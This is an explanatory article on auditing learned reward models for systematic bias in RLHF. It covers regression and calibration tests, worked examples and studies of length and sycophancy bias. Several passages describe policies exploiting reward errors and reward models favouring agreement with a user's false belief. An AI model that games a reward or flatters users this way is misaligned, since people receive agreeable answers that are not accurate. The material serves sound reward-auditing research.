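# Detecting systematic bias in the learned rewards used to train AI systems

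## How a reward is learned, and what it means for it to be biased

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer. People compare outputs from the system being trained, called the policy, and engineers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons. The policy is then trained to increase the reward model's score, which is called the learned reward and written r̂. The RLHF Book, an openly published textbook, traces the standard recipe for language models to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. The recipe has three stages: train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to preference data, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

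Training pushes the policy towards whatever raises the score. If a reward model scores long answers slightly too high, the policy's answers tend to get longer. It is therefore important to know whether the score errs in a consistent direction, which first requires understanding where the score comes from.

### From comparisons to a score

Raters usually see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one, which can be easier than scoring each response. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out that a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is safer or more accurate.

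The usual way of turning such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has some hidden strength, and that a rater picks A over B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is the exponential of a score, this becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(r̂(A) − r̂(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, while a response that leads by one point has a 73% chance and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. A point of learned reward is therefore a unit of log-odds and describes how reliably raters choose one response over another.

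To build the reward model, engineers normally take a language model and add a small layer that converts its final internal state into a single number. For each pair of responses, they use the model to score the chosen and rejected responses, then adjust it to reduce the loss −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected)). This loss is large when the rejected response scores higher and close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher. According to the RLHF Book, most practitioners train on the data only once to avoid overfitting.

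### From a score to a policy

The next stage maximises the learned reward, with a brake. The brake is a cost for moving away from the reference policy, π_ref, which is the model from which training starts. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write the objective for a prompt x and a response y as

maximise E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the weight β sets the price of moving. The policy that solves this problem has a known form:

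π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β).

The formula multiplies the probability that the reference policy gives each response by the exponential of the score divided by β, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose A scores one point above B. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of A against B by about 2.7. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. A smaller β lets the reward, including its mistakes, change the policy more. The formula is an idealisation. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the training algorithms in use only approximate it, and only near convergence and with a flexible enough model.

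### What comparisons leave open

Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score on one prompt and subtracting 2 from every score on another changes none of the predicted choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) states as a basic limit of the method that comparisons fix the score only up to a constant. The constant doesn't affect the optimal policy either, because it multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. But because the constant can differ between prompts, a response that scores 4.1 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2.3 on another.

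Let R be the true reward, the score a response would get if one could measure the intended objective directly. The error in the learned reward r̂ is e = r̂ − R, which makes sense only if the two are on a common scale. One way to handle this is to compare r̂(A) − r̂(B) with R(A) − R(B) for two responses A and B to the same prompt. Another is to subtract each prompt's average score first, as Shapira and colleagues do in their experiments.

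We also need to settle on a unit, because learned rewards are in log-odds, while an expert's verdict may be a mark out of ten or a pass/fail judgment. Unlike the constant, the unit affects training. Multiplying the reward by a number has the same effect as dividing β by that number, so two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can still lead to different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues stress.

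### Noise and bias

In a hypothetical example, one prompt has four responses, two short and two long, and two reward models score them on the same scale as the true reward.

| Response | True reward | Noisy model (error) | Biased model (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, short | 1.0 | 1.3 (+0.3) | 0.7 (−0.3) |
| B, short | 0.5 | 0.2 (−0.3) | 0.2 (−0.3) |
| C, long | 0.8 | 0.5 (−0.3) | 1.1 (+0.3) |
| D, long | 0.3 | 0.6 (+0.3) | 0.6 (+0.3) |

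By the usual measures the two models are equally good. Every error has the same size, each model's errors average zero, and each model puts two of the six possible pairs in the wrong order. Over thousands of prompts, the noisy model's errors would fall on long and short responses alike, so its average error on long responses would shrink towards zero. The biased model's average error would stay at +0.3 on long responses and −0.3 on short ones, however many prompts were added. Systematic bias is reward error that does not average out, because it varies predictably with some feature of the prompt or response. Training can exploit this kind of error across many prompts, since a policy that moves from short answers to long ones gains 0.6 points on average from the bias alone.

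A reward model normally gives the same text the same score each time, so its errors are not random like coin tosses. An error counts as noise only in the sense that no known feature predicts it, and a feature that nobody has checked may still predict it.

### Where bias can enter

The judges are the obvious source. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a rater's log-odds of choosing A over B as

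η + a · (R*(A) − R*(B)),

where R* is the reward the rater would assign after taking in everything relevant, a is the attention the rater gives to the comparison, and η is a default pull towards, say, the response shown first or the more familiar format. Raters can split evenly on a pair because the responses are about equally good. They can also split evenly because one response contains a serious flaw that takes effort to find, so that a is close to zero. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

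A stable default is in some ways worse, because it doesn't make the reward model fit its labels any less well. If raters favor a certain layout by b points, the fitted score for responses with that layout is a · R* + b. The model then reproduces the raters' choices perfectly, but it also carries their full bias.

The learned scores depend on which pairs are compared, even when the judges stay the same. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no single set of scores can reproduce the preferences exactly, training settles on the closest Bradley-Terry model, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. They also show that Bradley-Terry holds exactly when the preferred responses come from one source and the rejected responses come independently from another, as when developers pair a "good" generator with a "bad" one. A response's score is then the logarithm of how many times more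 likely the good source was to produce it than the bad source. Any verbal habit of the good source therefore raises the score, even if the habit has nothing to do with why the source is good.

The form of the fitted model can also bias the reward. A single score per response cannot represent preferences that run in a circle, or even preferences that all point the right way but with inconsistent strength. In an example from Xing, response A is better than response B, and both are better than response C. Raters pay ten times as much attention when comparing B with C as when comparing A with C, so B beats C by a wide margin and A beats C narrowly. The majority is right in every comparison, yet the fitted scores put B above A, and more votes from the same raters would not help. This example is artificial, but Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous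 model responses, and found a circular component larger than sampling noise can explain. Uneven attention would produce that pattern, but presumably a mixture of users who want different things would too, and the votes alone do not show which was the cause.

The last source of bias is the pretrained language model from which a reward model is built, which is in place before anyone collects a comparison. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, by scoring one-word answers to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words of individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based ones did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words of relationship, such as "love", higher. The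 researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training, but with about 77,000 comparisons it stopped narrowing roughly a third of the way through. The Llama and Gemma versions came together only with around 100,000 comparisons, and versions built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. One-word answers are a narrow test, and the models in the controlled runs were small. But because those runs used the same judges and pairs, the difference has to come from the pretrained model.

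### Biased against what?

Nobody observes the true reward, so every test of bias uses a stand-in. Three are common: the training labels, which are the cheapest; more careful judgements from people with extra time, expertise or tools; and verified outcomes, such as whether a program runs correctly or a date is right. When auditors obtain careful judgements or verified outcomes for a small sample, they use them as trusted labels.

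Whether a reward is biased depends on the standard it is compared with. Suppose a user states a false belief, and hurried raters prefer the reply that agrees with it over the reply that corrects it 60% of the time. A reward model that predicts exactly 60% has no error against these training labels, but it is biased towards agreement when compared with the choices of raters who look the matter up, or with the fact itself. Public reward models also favour agreement on some questions. Shapira and colleagues took a set of questions that each contained a user's mistake and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each one. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

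Verified outcomes are not always the right standard, though. Suppose two programs both pass their tests, but one is unreadable. A reward model that scores the unreadable one lower is wrong according to the tests, but an experienced programmer would agree with it. Whether the lower score counts as bias depends on what the designers wanted.

When the objective is human opinion, a reward model's bias can be measured only against a specified population, because the model can match one population closely and another poorly. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven open reward models to score every answer option to survey questions, then converted the scores into distributions of opinion to compare with people's answers. The data came from OpinionQA, which draws on American polls by the Pew Research Center and covers 60 demographic groups, and PRISM, a collection of feedback from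 people who had talked with language models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement with PRISM's respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across the reward models. The models were more consistent in which groups they matched well or badly on OpinionQA (an average rank correlation of 0.67), and they came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Describing the intended group in the prompt changed the results very little.

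The details call for caution because Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and multiple-choice opinions are very different from the free text that reward models normally score. The conversion into a distribution also depends on how widely a model spreads its scores, so part of the variation between 0.732 and 0.930 may reflect differences in scale rather than opinion. Elle argues that only relative rankings matter, because reward models with the same rankings would produce the same trained model. That claim is too strong when training uses a KL penalty, given the effect of scale that Lamparth and colleagues describe.

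Some training uses no reward model. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer, and developers use the result directly as the reward. A checker can also make consistent errors. For example, one that compares answers as text and has "0.5" as the correct answer will reject "1/2" every time. But this error comes from a rule that somebody wrote, and developers can fix it by rewriting the rule. Shapira and colleagues therefore treat bias in a verifiable reward as a failure of specification, and bias in a learned reward as a "statistical footprint of the feedback distribution". A learned reward has no faulty line to correct, so developers have to infer the error from data. Outcome reward models fall in between. They are learned models that predict from a solution's text whether it is correct, and their training labels often come from a checker. If the checker rejects "1/2",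 the labels will mark it wrong, and the model can add errors of its own by scoring solutions higher for any feature that happened to accompany correct solutions in the training set.

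## Testing whether the reward's errors can be predicted

If a learned reward is unbiased, no information available at the time of scoring should predict its error. Suppose an auditor can infer, just from seeing that a response is long, that its score is probably too high. The length was equally visible to the reward model, which could have allowed for it and did not. In symbols, the requirement is

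E[e | z] = 0

for every feature z of the prompt or response. The error averages zero among long responses, among short ones, among replies that agree with the user, and so on. Large errors are compatible with this, provided that no feature predicts their direction.

### The test step by step

The auditor draws prompts, each with at least two responses, from the audit distribution, which is the fixed set of prompts and responses used for testing. People or procedures that don't see the learned reward then give every response a trusted label. These labels can be somewhat noisy. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which compared preference models with human choices on features such as length, jargon and vagueness, took the majority of three judgements per example and still warned of noise in the result. Noise unrelated to the feature being tested only makes the test less sensitive.

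The scores and labels must then share a scale. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one method, using language-model judges, which developers prompt to rate responses. It assumes that a hidden continuous score determines each rating on a five-level scale. A response gets a 3 when its hidden score falls between two cut-off points. Fitting the cut-offs to the data converts both human and machine ratings into scores in log-odds, the unit that reward models already use.

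Next, the auditor subtracts each prompt's average error from the errors on that prompt. This removes the undetermined constant and any other error that all responses to the prompt share. The auditor can still test whether a bias differs between kinds of prompt, for example whether the reward model overrates long responses more on medical questions than on cooking questions.

The regression itself is

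e = a + c·z + u,

where u is the part of the error that z does not predict and c is the change in average error when z rises by one unit. If c differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the reward has a systematic bias associated with z.

In a worked example, an auditor has 400 responses, one long and one short for each of 200 prompts. The mean error over all 400 is exactly zero. But it is +0.2 for the long responses and −0.2 for the short ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The gap is 0.4, and its standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce, is

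√(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1.

The overall mean error does not reveal the gap between long and short responses, but dividing that gap by its standard error gives a t-statistic of 4. If long and short responses had the same average error, a gap this large in either direction would occur in fewer than one sample in 10,000.

Length accounts for only about 4% of the variance of the errors here, so the bias is easy to miss on a scatter plot. Training can still greatly amplify it. If β = 0.1 and the errors are measured in the same units as the reward, the formula for the optimal policy implies that a bias of 0.4 multiplies the odds of a long answer against a short one by about 55.

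That example tested only length, but auditors usually test many features. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses seven (length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy), and Maia Polo and colleagues began with 47. Someone who tests 47 unrelated features at the usual 5% threshold has a 91% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of features, which gives about 0.001 for 47 features. A t-statistic of 4 easily meets this threshold, but one of 2.5 fails. Maia Polo and colleagues instead used the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, even when the features are correlated.

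Neither correction works if the number of features considered is unknown. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes an automated search that generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses and condensed them into six candidate mechanisms. Such a search discards an unknown number of possibilities. Researchers can guard against this by holding back part of the sample, choosing the features without looking at it, and then checking whether the coefficients have the same sign and a similar size there.

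### The regression economists use

Economists faced a similar problem with forecasts of national income and spending. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, proposed regressing the outcome on the forecast. With R for the outcome and r̂ for the forecast, the equation is

R = a + b·r̂ + u,

and the test is whether a = 0 and b = 1 jointly. If both hold, the best guess of the outcome is the forecast itself. A nonzero a with b = 1 means that the forecasts are too low or too high by a constant amount. A slope below 1 means that they are too extreme, with the high forecasts too high and the low ones too low relative to the average.

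Mincer and Zarnowitz applied the test to American business forecasts for 1953 to 1963. One group's forecasts of consumer spending averaged $287.6 billion a year, against an actual average of $296.4 billion. The slope was 0.93, and the constant shortfall made up 76% of the mean squared error, so the group could have removed most of that error by adding the same amount to every forecast. However, Mincer and Zarnowitz point out that a biased forecast can have smaller errors than an unbiased one.

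To look for a particular bias, one adds a feature:

R = a + b·r̂ + c·z + u.

If c is not zero, then z helps to predict the outcome even for someone who already has the forecast.

The test of b = 1 does not carry over to learned rewards. A slope of 0.93 is meaningful when the forecast and the outcome are both in dollars, but a learned reward and its labels share no unit. Doubling every learned reward halves b, so an auditor can get b = 1 by rescaling the rewards. The intercept is also uninformative, because each prompt's constant is arbitrary. The slope is meaningful only if the auditor interprets score differences as probabilities of winning and compares those with observed frequencies, which is a test of calibration.

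A change of unit cannot make a zero coefficient on z nonzero, but the coefficient can be nonzero even when the reward has no bias. Suppose long responses are better than short ones by 0.4 points on average. Within each length group, the true reward has variance 1, and the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent, mean-zero noise, also with variance 1. The average error is then zero for both long and short responses.

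Half the variation in the learned reward within each group is noise, so the regression gives b = 0.5. Long responses score 0.4 higher on average, but a slope of 0.5 accounts for only 0.2 of this real difference. The regression assigns the remaining 0.2 to the coefficient on length. An auditor who took this coefficient as a measure of bias would conclude that the reward model underrates long responses. Regressing e on length correctly gives zero, because the noise averages to zero in both groups.

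The coefficient of 0.2 is arithmetically correct, and somebody who wants the best guess of the true reward should use length alongside a noisy score. But the coefficient isn't evidence that the score is wrong in a direction that depends on length.

This affects how to read one of the largest comparisons of human and machine judgement. Maia Polo and colleagues examined six language-model judges on BigGen Bench, a collection of responses that people rated against detailed rubrics, and on 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They grouped correlated features, which cut the original 47 by roughly 30% on BigGen Bench and 20% on the Arena data. All six judges appeared to give less weight to length than people did, with coefficients from −0.39 to −0.83 on BigGen Bench and from −0.54 to −2.05 on the Arena data. This is surprising because earlier work had reported that such judges favour long answers.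 Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the findings differ because the earlier work compared whole systems rather than individual responses.

Noise may be part of the explanation. The procedure used by Maia Polo and colleagues fits human ratings to the judge's score and the features together, and it assumes that the judge's score is an exact function of the human score and those features. If the judges also make errors unrelated to any feature, and people like long and creative answers, both features would get coefficients like those the study found. Noise would also keep the ratio of the two coefficients similar across judges. In the Arena results, the coefficient on length is between about 1.5 and 1.7 times the coefficient on creativity for every judge, although the coefficients themselves vary almost fourfold. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the similar profiles to shared training sources,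 which is also possible. They name model misspecification as their method's main limitation, and the coefficients alone cannot show which explanation is right.

One can also reverse the regression and predict the learned reward from the true reward and z. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether language-model judges favour their own output, regresses judges' ratings on human reference ratings and on each answer's length relative to the other answers to the same prompt. The judges' ratings rose with length. Noise in the judges' ratings doesn't bias this regression, but noise in the human ratings does, in the opposite direction to judge noise in the original regression. If human ratings capture only part of the quality of good long answers, the regression attributes the rest to length, and the judge seems to overrate length.

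| Regression | Needs a common scale? | What can produce a false bias |
|---|---|---|
| R on r̂ and z | No | Noise in the learned reward |
| r̂ on R and z | No | Noise in the trusted labels |
| e on z | Yes | A wrong choice of scale |

The regression of e on z is robust to noise, but its result depends on the scale of the learned reward. If the learned reward is exactly half the true reward, and the true reward is 0.4 higher for long responses than for short ones, the error will be 0.2 lower for long responses. Rescaling scores and labels to the same standard deviation does not solve this, because noise increases the spread of the learned reward and the rescaling then shrinks its signal. Running both of the other regressions as well is a sensible check. Noise pushes their estimates of bias in opposite directions, so if both show that the reward model overrates length, noise is not the reason.

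### Estimates that drift

A related test needs no trusted labels. A forecaster who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today. A rational forecaster's estimates therefore form a martingale, which means that the expected value of tomorrow's estimate, given everything known today, equals today's estimate. The estimates may move a great deal as evidence arrives, but nobody should be able to use today's information to predict whether they will rise or fall on average.

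Economists have used the property to judge beliefs without knowing what the right beliefs were. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) measures the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. It proves that a rational person's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Take the probability that two coin tosses both come up heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0, a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, a movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the fall in uncertainty from 0.25 × 0.75 to 0.

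When they applied this to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found that the forecasters' beliefs moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. These beliefs tended to drift back towards 50%. But large random errors in recording beliefs also increase movement, so this measure cannot distinguish excessive changes in belief from recording errors.

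He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, adapted the idea to language models. They had models reason about a question, and a separate judge model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed on a scale from 0 to 1. They then regressed the change in belief on the earlier belief:

change = β₀ + M · (earlier belief) + ε.

The slope M is the Martingale Score, which would be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive slope means that views that start high tend to rise relative to views that start low, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

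The study covered six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions came from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether to accept papers at a machine-learning conference. Each model reasoned alone or debated a copy of itself, and was told to think critically, told to stick to its initial view, or given no special instruction. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instruction had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit questions. A score of 0.1 means that if two beliefs are 0.5 apart, the higher one gains 0.05 on the lower at each step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over a long argument. The instruction to think critically made little difference on average.

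Debate gave a less uniform picture. On forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 debate scores were negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

He and colleagues compared the scores with accuracy where outcomes were available. In forecasting, set-ups with scores further from zero were also less accurate, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. When models reasoned alone, set-ups with a score near 0.04 did worse than always answering 50%. The study did not establish the same link for paper decisions, possibly because acceptance is itself a noisy standard. The evidence for a link with accuracy is therefore a correlation across set-ups in forecasting only, controlling for the model, instruction and style of reasoning.

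Random mistakes by the judge model are unlikely to explain the positive scores. If the judge rates the earlier belief too high by chance, the measured change is too low by the same amount, which pushes the slope down. But a model might also produce a positive score by opening with cautious phrases and stating the same view more firmly as it goes on. Its expressed belief would then drift predictably even though the reasoning hadn't distorted anything. The study deliberately measures what the models express and makes no claim about any belief behind the text.

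He and colleagues tested beliefs about questions, so applying their method to rewards is an extension. The natural case is a judge that scores a response immediately, then scores it again after longer deliberation or after consulting sources. An auditor could regress the change in score on the first score and on features of the response. If deliberation lowers the scores of long responses by 0.2 on average and leaves short ones unchanged, the first scores were too high for long responses by the standard of the later ones. The method won't detect a judge's bias toward long responses if the judge overrates them by the same amount both times.

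Scale is also a problem for the movement test. Augenblick and Rabin show that no amount of movement is suspicious in an estimate whose possible range is unknown. Repeated swings between 0.01 and 0.99 are very odd for a probability, but unremarkable if the final value could lie anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. Raw learned rewards have no fixed range, so the test would have to use the probability that one response beats another.

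### Regressing scores instead of errors

Some audits identify what raises the reward without assessing whether it should. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) did this for an early open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, a 435-million-parameter model now mainly of historical interest. The study used about 160,800 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset, in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful response. GPT-4 Turbo marked every text for 19 features. Two were intended (helpfulness and harmlessness), and the study calls the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, spoilers. It then regressed the reward on all the features, with a separate constant for each prompt and a Bonferroni correction.

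They ran the same regression on an earlier version of the reward model that had not been trained on this dataset. From the earlier version to the later one, the coefficient on harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, while that on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on the preferences evidently taught the model to reward harmless text, and it reduced but did not eliminate the reward for eloquence.

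But a coefficient of 0.81 on eloquence is not a bias of 0.81. If experts would also give eloquent answers 0.81 points more, other features being equal, the reward model is right about eloquence. If they would give them nothing extra, the whole 0.81 is bias. The two kinds of regression have an exact relation when they use the same responses and features:

coefficient for e = coefficient for r̂ − coefficient for R.

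SEAL estimates the middle term. Estimating the last term requires trusted labels. Checking the reward for intended features also requires them, since 2.09 points for harmlessness might be too much or too little.

Revel and colleagues came closer to testing errors by examining where the reward model disagreed with the human choices. The trained model scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs, and in 8% of pairs it disagreed with the human choice where the earlier version had agreed. Disagreement was more likely when the rejected response had attractive features or the chosen one had unattractive ones. But errors were judged against the training data itself, and GPT-4 Turbo's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness did not separate the two responses in 73% of pairs. Many of the disagreements may therefore reflect near-ties or careless choices by raters.

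### Correlated features and small samples

Long responses tend to have more headings, detail and caveats. If a reward model overrates headings and an auditor tests only length, length will get a positive coefficient. Testing both at once helps in principle, but the regression can separate their effects only by using responses where length and headings don't go together, such as long answers without headings.

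An audit of the reward model ArmoRM gives an idea of how strong such correlations can be. ArmoRM produces 19 separate scores with names like "helpfulness" and "safety", then combines them. The audit, a blog post titled *do reward models encode what their labels claim*, reports correlations across 1,600 responses of 0.943 between helpfulness and correctness and 0.863 between safety and honesty. Of the 171 pairs of scores, 25 had correlations above 0.7. The post is a weak source, because LessWrong's automated moderation rejected it and it has had no review, but the calculation is simple and anyone with the model can repeat it.

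If two features in a regression have a correlation of 0.943, the standard error of each coefficient is about three times what it would be without the other feature. An auditor would need about nine times as many labels to recover the lost precision. Revel and colleagues dropped features that the others predicted so well that the coefficient's variance was more than five times its normal value. Maia Polo and colleagues merged correlated features into one variable. Merging gives a steadier estimate, but if the merged variable combines length and headings, developers can't tell which of the two to correct. Choosing responses in which the features vary separately is often better, as is editing one feature while holding the rest fixed. Editing also gives evidence about cause, while a regression on unedited responses can show only an association.

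Sample size limits which gaps an auditor can detect, even when testing a single feature. With 400 responses and a standard error of 0.1, a test at the 5% threshold will usually detect a true gap of 0.3, but it will detect a gap of 0.1 only about 17% of the time. Detecting the smaller gap 80% of the time takes more than 3,000 labelled responses. Correcting for many features makes gaps harder to detect. If length were one of 47 features under a Bonferroni correction, the test would miss even a true gap of 0.4 in about a quarter of samples of 400.

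A non-significant result is weak evidence of no bias. Maia Polo and colleagues found no significant differences between judges and people on the technical questions in their Arena data. They suggest that the differences arise mainly on subjective questions, but warn that splitting the data left less of it to analyse. A confidence interval is more useful than just reporting whether the result is significant. If the interval for the gap runs from −0.05 to 0.35, the auditor has ruled out a large bias against length but not a substantial bias in its favour.

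### Labels that share the bias

The test measures error against the trusted labels, so it cannot detect a bias that the labels share. If the learned reward and the labellers both overrate long responses by 0.4, the measured gap is zero. If only the labellers overrate length, the test will show a bias against length in a reward model that has none. In both cases, more labels from the same source would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong estimate.

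Labels from language models are a particular concern because Christian and colleagues found that reward models inherit value biases from their pretrained models. A labeller from the same family as the reward model may therefore share its biases. Models trained by different organisations can also agree with each other and disagree with people. In the SEAL study, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86% of the pairs that both versions of the reward model got right, but in only 34% of the pairs that both got wrong. Either GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model shared a bias or both were correcting poor human labels, and more labels from GPT-4 Turbo could not show which.

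A labeller needs to be checked against people more than once. A language-model judge of short stories had agreed well with human raters in its original setting. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested such a judge on stories by newer models, half of them by models that reason at length before they write. The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while human preferences were mixed, and it agreed with people only 64.9% of the time overall. Its scores also correlated with a wider range of surface features than human preferences did, including a correlation of −0.70 between sentence length and its score for engagement. If these scores were used as labels for a reward model that also prefers short sentences, they would hide much of the bias.

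Verified outcomes, where they exist, avoid the problem of biased labels. *BiasScope* (2026), which automates the search for biases in language-model judges, tests its candidates on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code questions with objectively correct answers, because preference labels could introduce length biases. Matters of taste have no such answers, and the best available substitute is labels from sources with different biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found that three favoured longer responses while the fourth, Skywork, did not. If a reward model overrates length by a similar amount when measured against Skywork's labels and against those of careful human raters, the result is less likely to come from a length bias in one set of labels.

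## Checking whether stated preferences match observed frequencies

Regressing reward errors on features requires scores and labels on a common scale, and a poor choice of scale can create the appearance of bias where there is none. A calibration test avoids this by turning the difference between two scores into a probability, which an auditor can compare with how often each response wins. If a reward model gives its preferred response a 70% chance of winning in each of 1,000 pairs, the preferred response should win in about 700 of them.

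For a reward model fitted to comparisons in the usual way, the Bradley-Terry formula used in training converts a score difference into a preference probability by applying the logistic function σ. A response that leads by 0.85 points has a 70% predicted chance of being preferred, and one that leads by 2.2 points has a 90% chance.

Reward models whose scores are not log-odds need a different conversion. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces OPRM, a reward model that gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9 instead of a single score. The chance that response A beats response B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. If both responses are equally likely to get any of the nine ratings, they tie one time in nine, and each beats the other only 44% of the time. An auditor who compares these probabilities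 with forced choices first has to divide the probability of a tie between the two responses.

### Reliability diagrams, calibration error and the Brier score

The auditor starts with pairs of responses from the audit distribution and a trusted label for the better response in each pair. The response with the higher score is the favourite, and its predicted probability of being better lies between 50% and 100%. The auditor sorts the pairs into bins by this probability, for example 50–60% and 60–70%, and computes each bin's average probability and the share of its pairs in which the label agrees with the favourite. A reliability diagram plots this share against the average probability. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

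Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of pairs in bin b, n is the total, and confidence_b is the average probability in the bin. Suppose the favourite wins 58% of 400 pairs with a stated chance of 60%, 70% of 400 pairs at 75%, and 80% of 200 pairs at 95%. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.058, or 5.8 percentage points. More than half of it comes from the 200 most confident pairs.

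An ECE of zero is not a realistic standard, because the observed shares vary by chance. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 1,000 pairs, spread evenly over ten bins between 50% and 100%, would have an ECE of about 3 points. A low ECE also doesn't imply useful predictions. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, point out that a predictor can reach an ECE of zero by predicting the average success rate for every case.

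For these pairs, the Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the favourite's probability and y is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses. If a model gives each of 1,000 favourites a 70% chance and 700 win, its Brier score is 0.21 even though its calibration is perfect. The score would be lower if the model could tell which favourites were more likely to win. The Brier score and ECE can therefore rank methods differently. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared ways of tracking a reward model's uncertainty on a simulated walking task. The paper's own method had the lowest ECE, but a set of separately trained models had the lowest Brier score. The comparison used only three random seeds, so the order of the methods is less certain than the fact that the two measures can produce different rankings.

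### What Platt scaling can repair

When a reward model is overconfident, the simplest repair is Platt scaling, which replaces the raw probability with

p = σ(a·d + b),

where d is the difference between the two scores. The auditor fits a and b on some of the labelled pairs and tests the result on the rest. If a is 0.5 and b is zero, a lead of 2.2 points becomes 75% instead of 90%. Temperature scaling is the special case with b fixed at zero.

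Temperature scaling with a positive scale factor a never changes which response ranks higher, so it can't correct a wrong ranking. It does affect training, where rescaling the reward acts like changing β. Platt scaling uses only the score difference, so two pairs with the same difference get the same probability, even if the higher-scoring response is a long medical answer in one and a short poem in the other. It can therefore correct errors that depend on the size of the difference, but not errors that depend on anything else about the responses.

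### Errors that cancel between groups

Suppose a reward model gives the higher-scoring response a 70% chance of being preferred in each of 1,000 pairs. The auditor splits the pairs by whether that response is the longer or the shorter of the two.

| Pairs | Number | Stated chance | Favourite wins | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite is longer | 500 | 70% | 300 | 60% |
| Favourite is shorter | 500 | 70% | 400 | 80% |
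| All | 1,000 | 70% | 700 | 70% |

The overall ECE is exactly zero, but the model is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. The 20-point gap between the groups is about seven times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Platt scaling on the favourites' leads does not help because every pair has the same lead of 0.85 points.

Converting the frequencies back into log-odds shows the size of the bias. A 60% chance corresponds to a lead of 0.41, so the lead is 0.44 too large when the longer response is the favourite. An 80% chance corresponds to a lead of 1.39, so the lead is 0.54 too small when the shorter response is the favourite. In both groups, the longer response's reward is about half a point too high relative to the shorter one's.

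The cancellation also depends on how the auditor orders the responses in each pair. If the diagram plots the longer response's chance of being preferred instead of the favourite's, it has one point at a stated chance of 70% and an observed 60%, and another at 30% and 20%. Both lie 10 points below the diagonal, so the ECE is 10 points. Platt scaling fitted with the longer response first gives a = 1.06 and b = −0.49, so b now measures the bias towards length. With the two responses in random order, b should be close to zero, because swapping them has to turn p into 1 − p.

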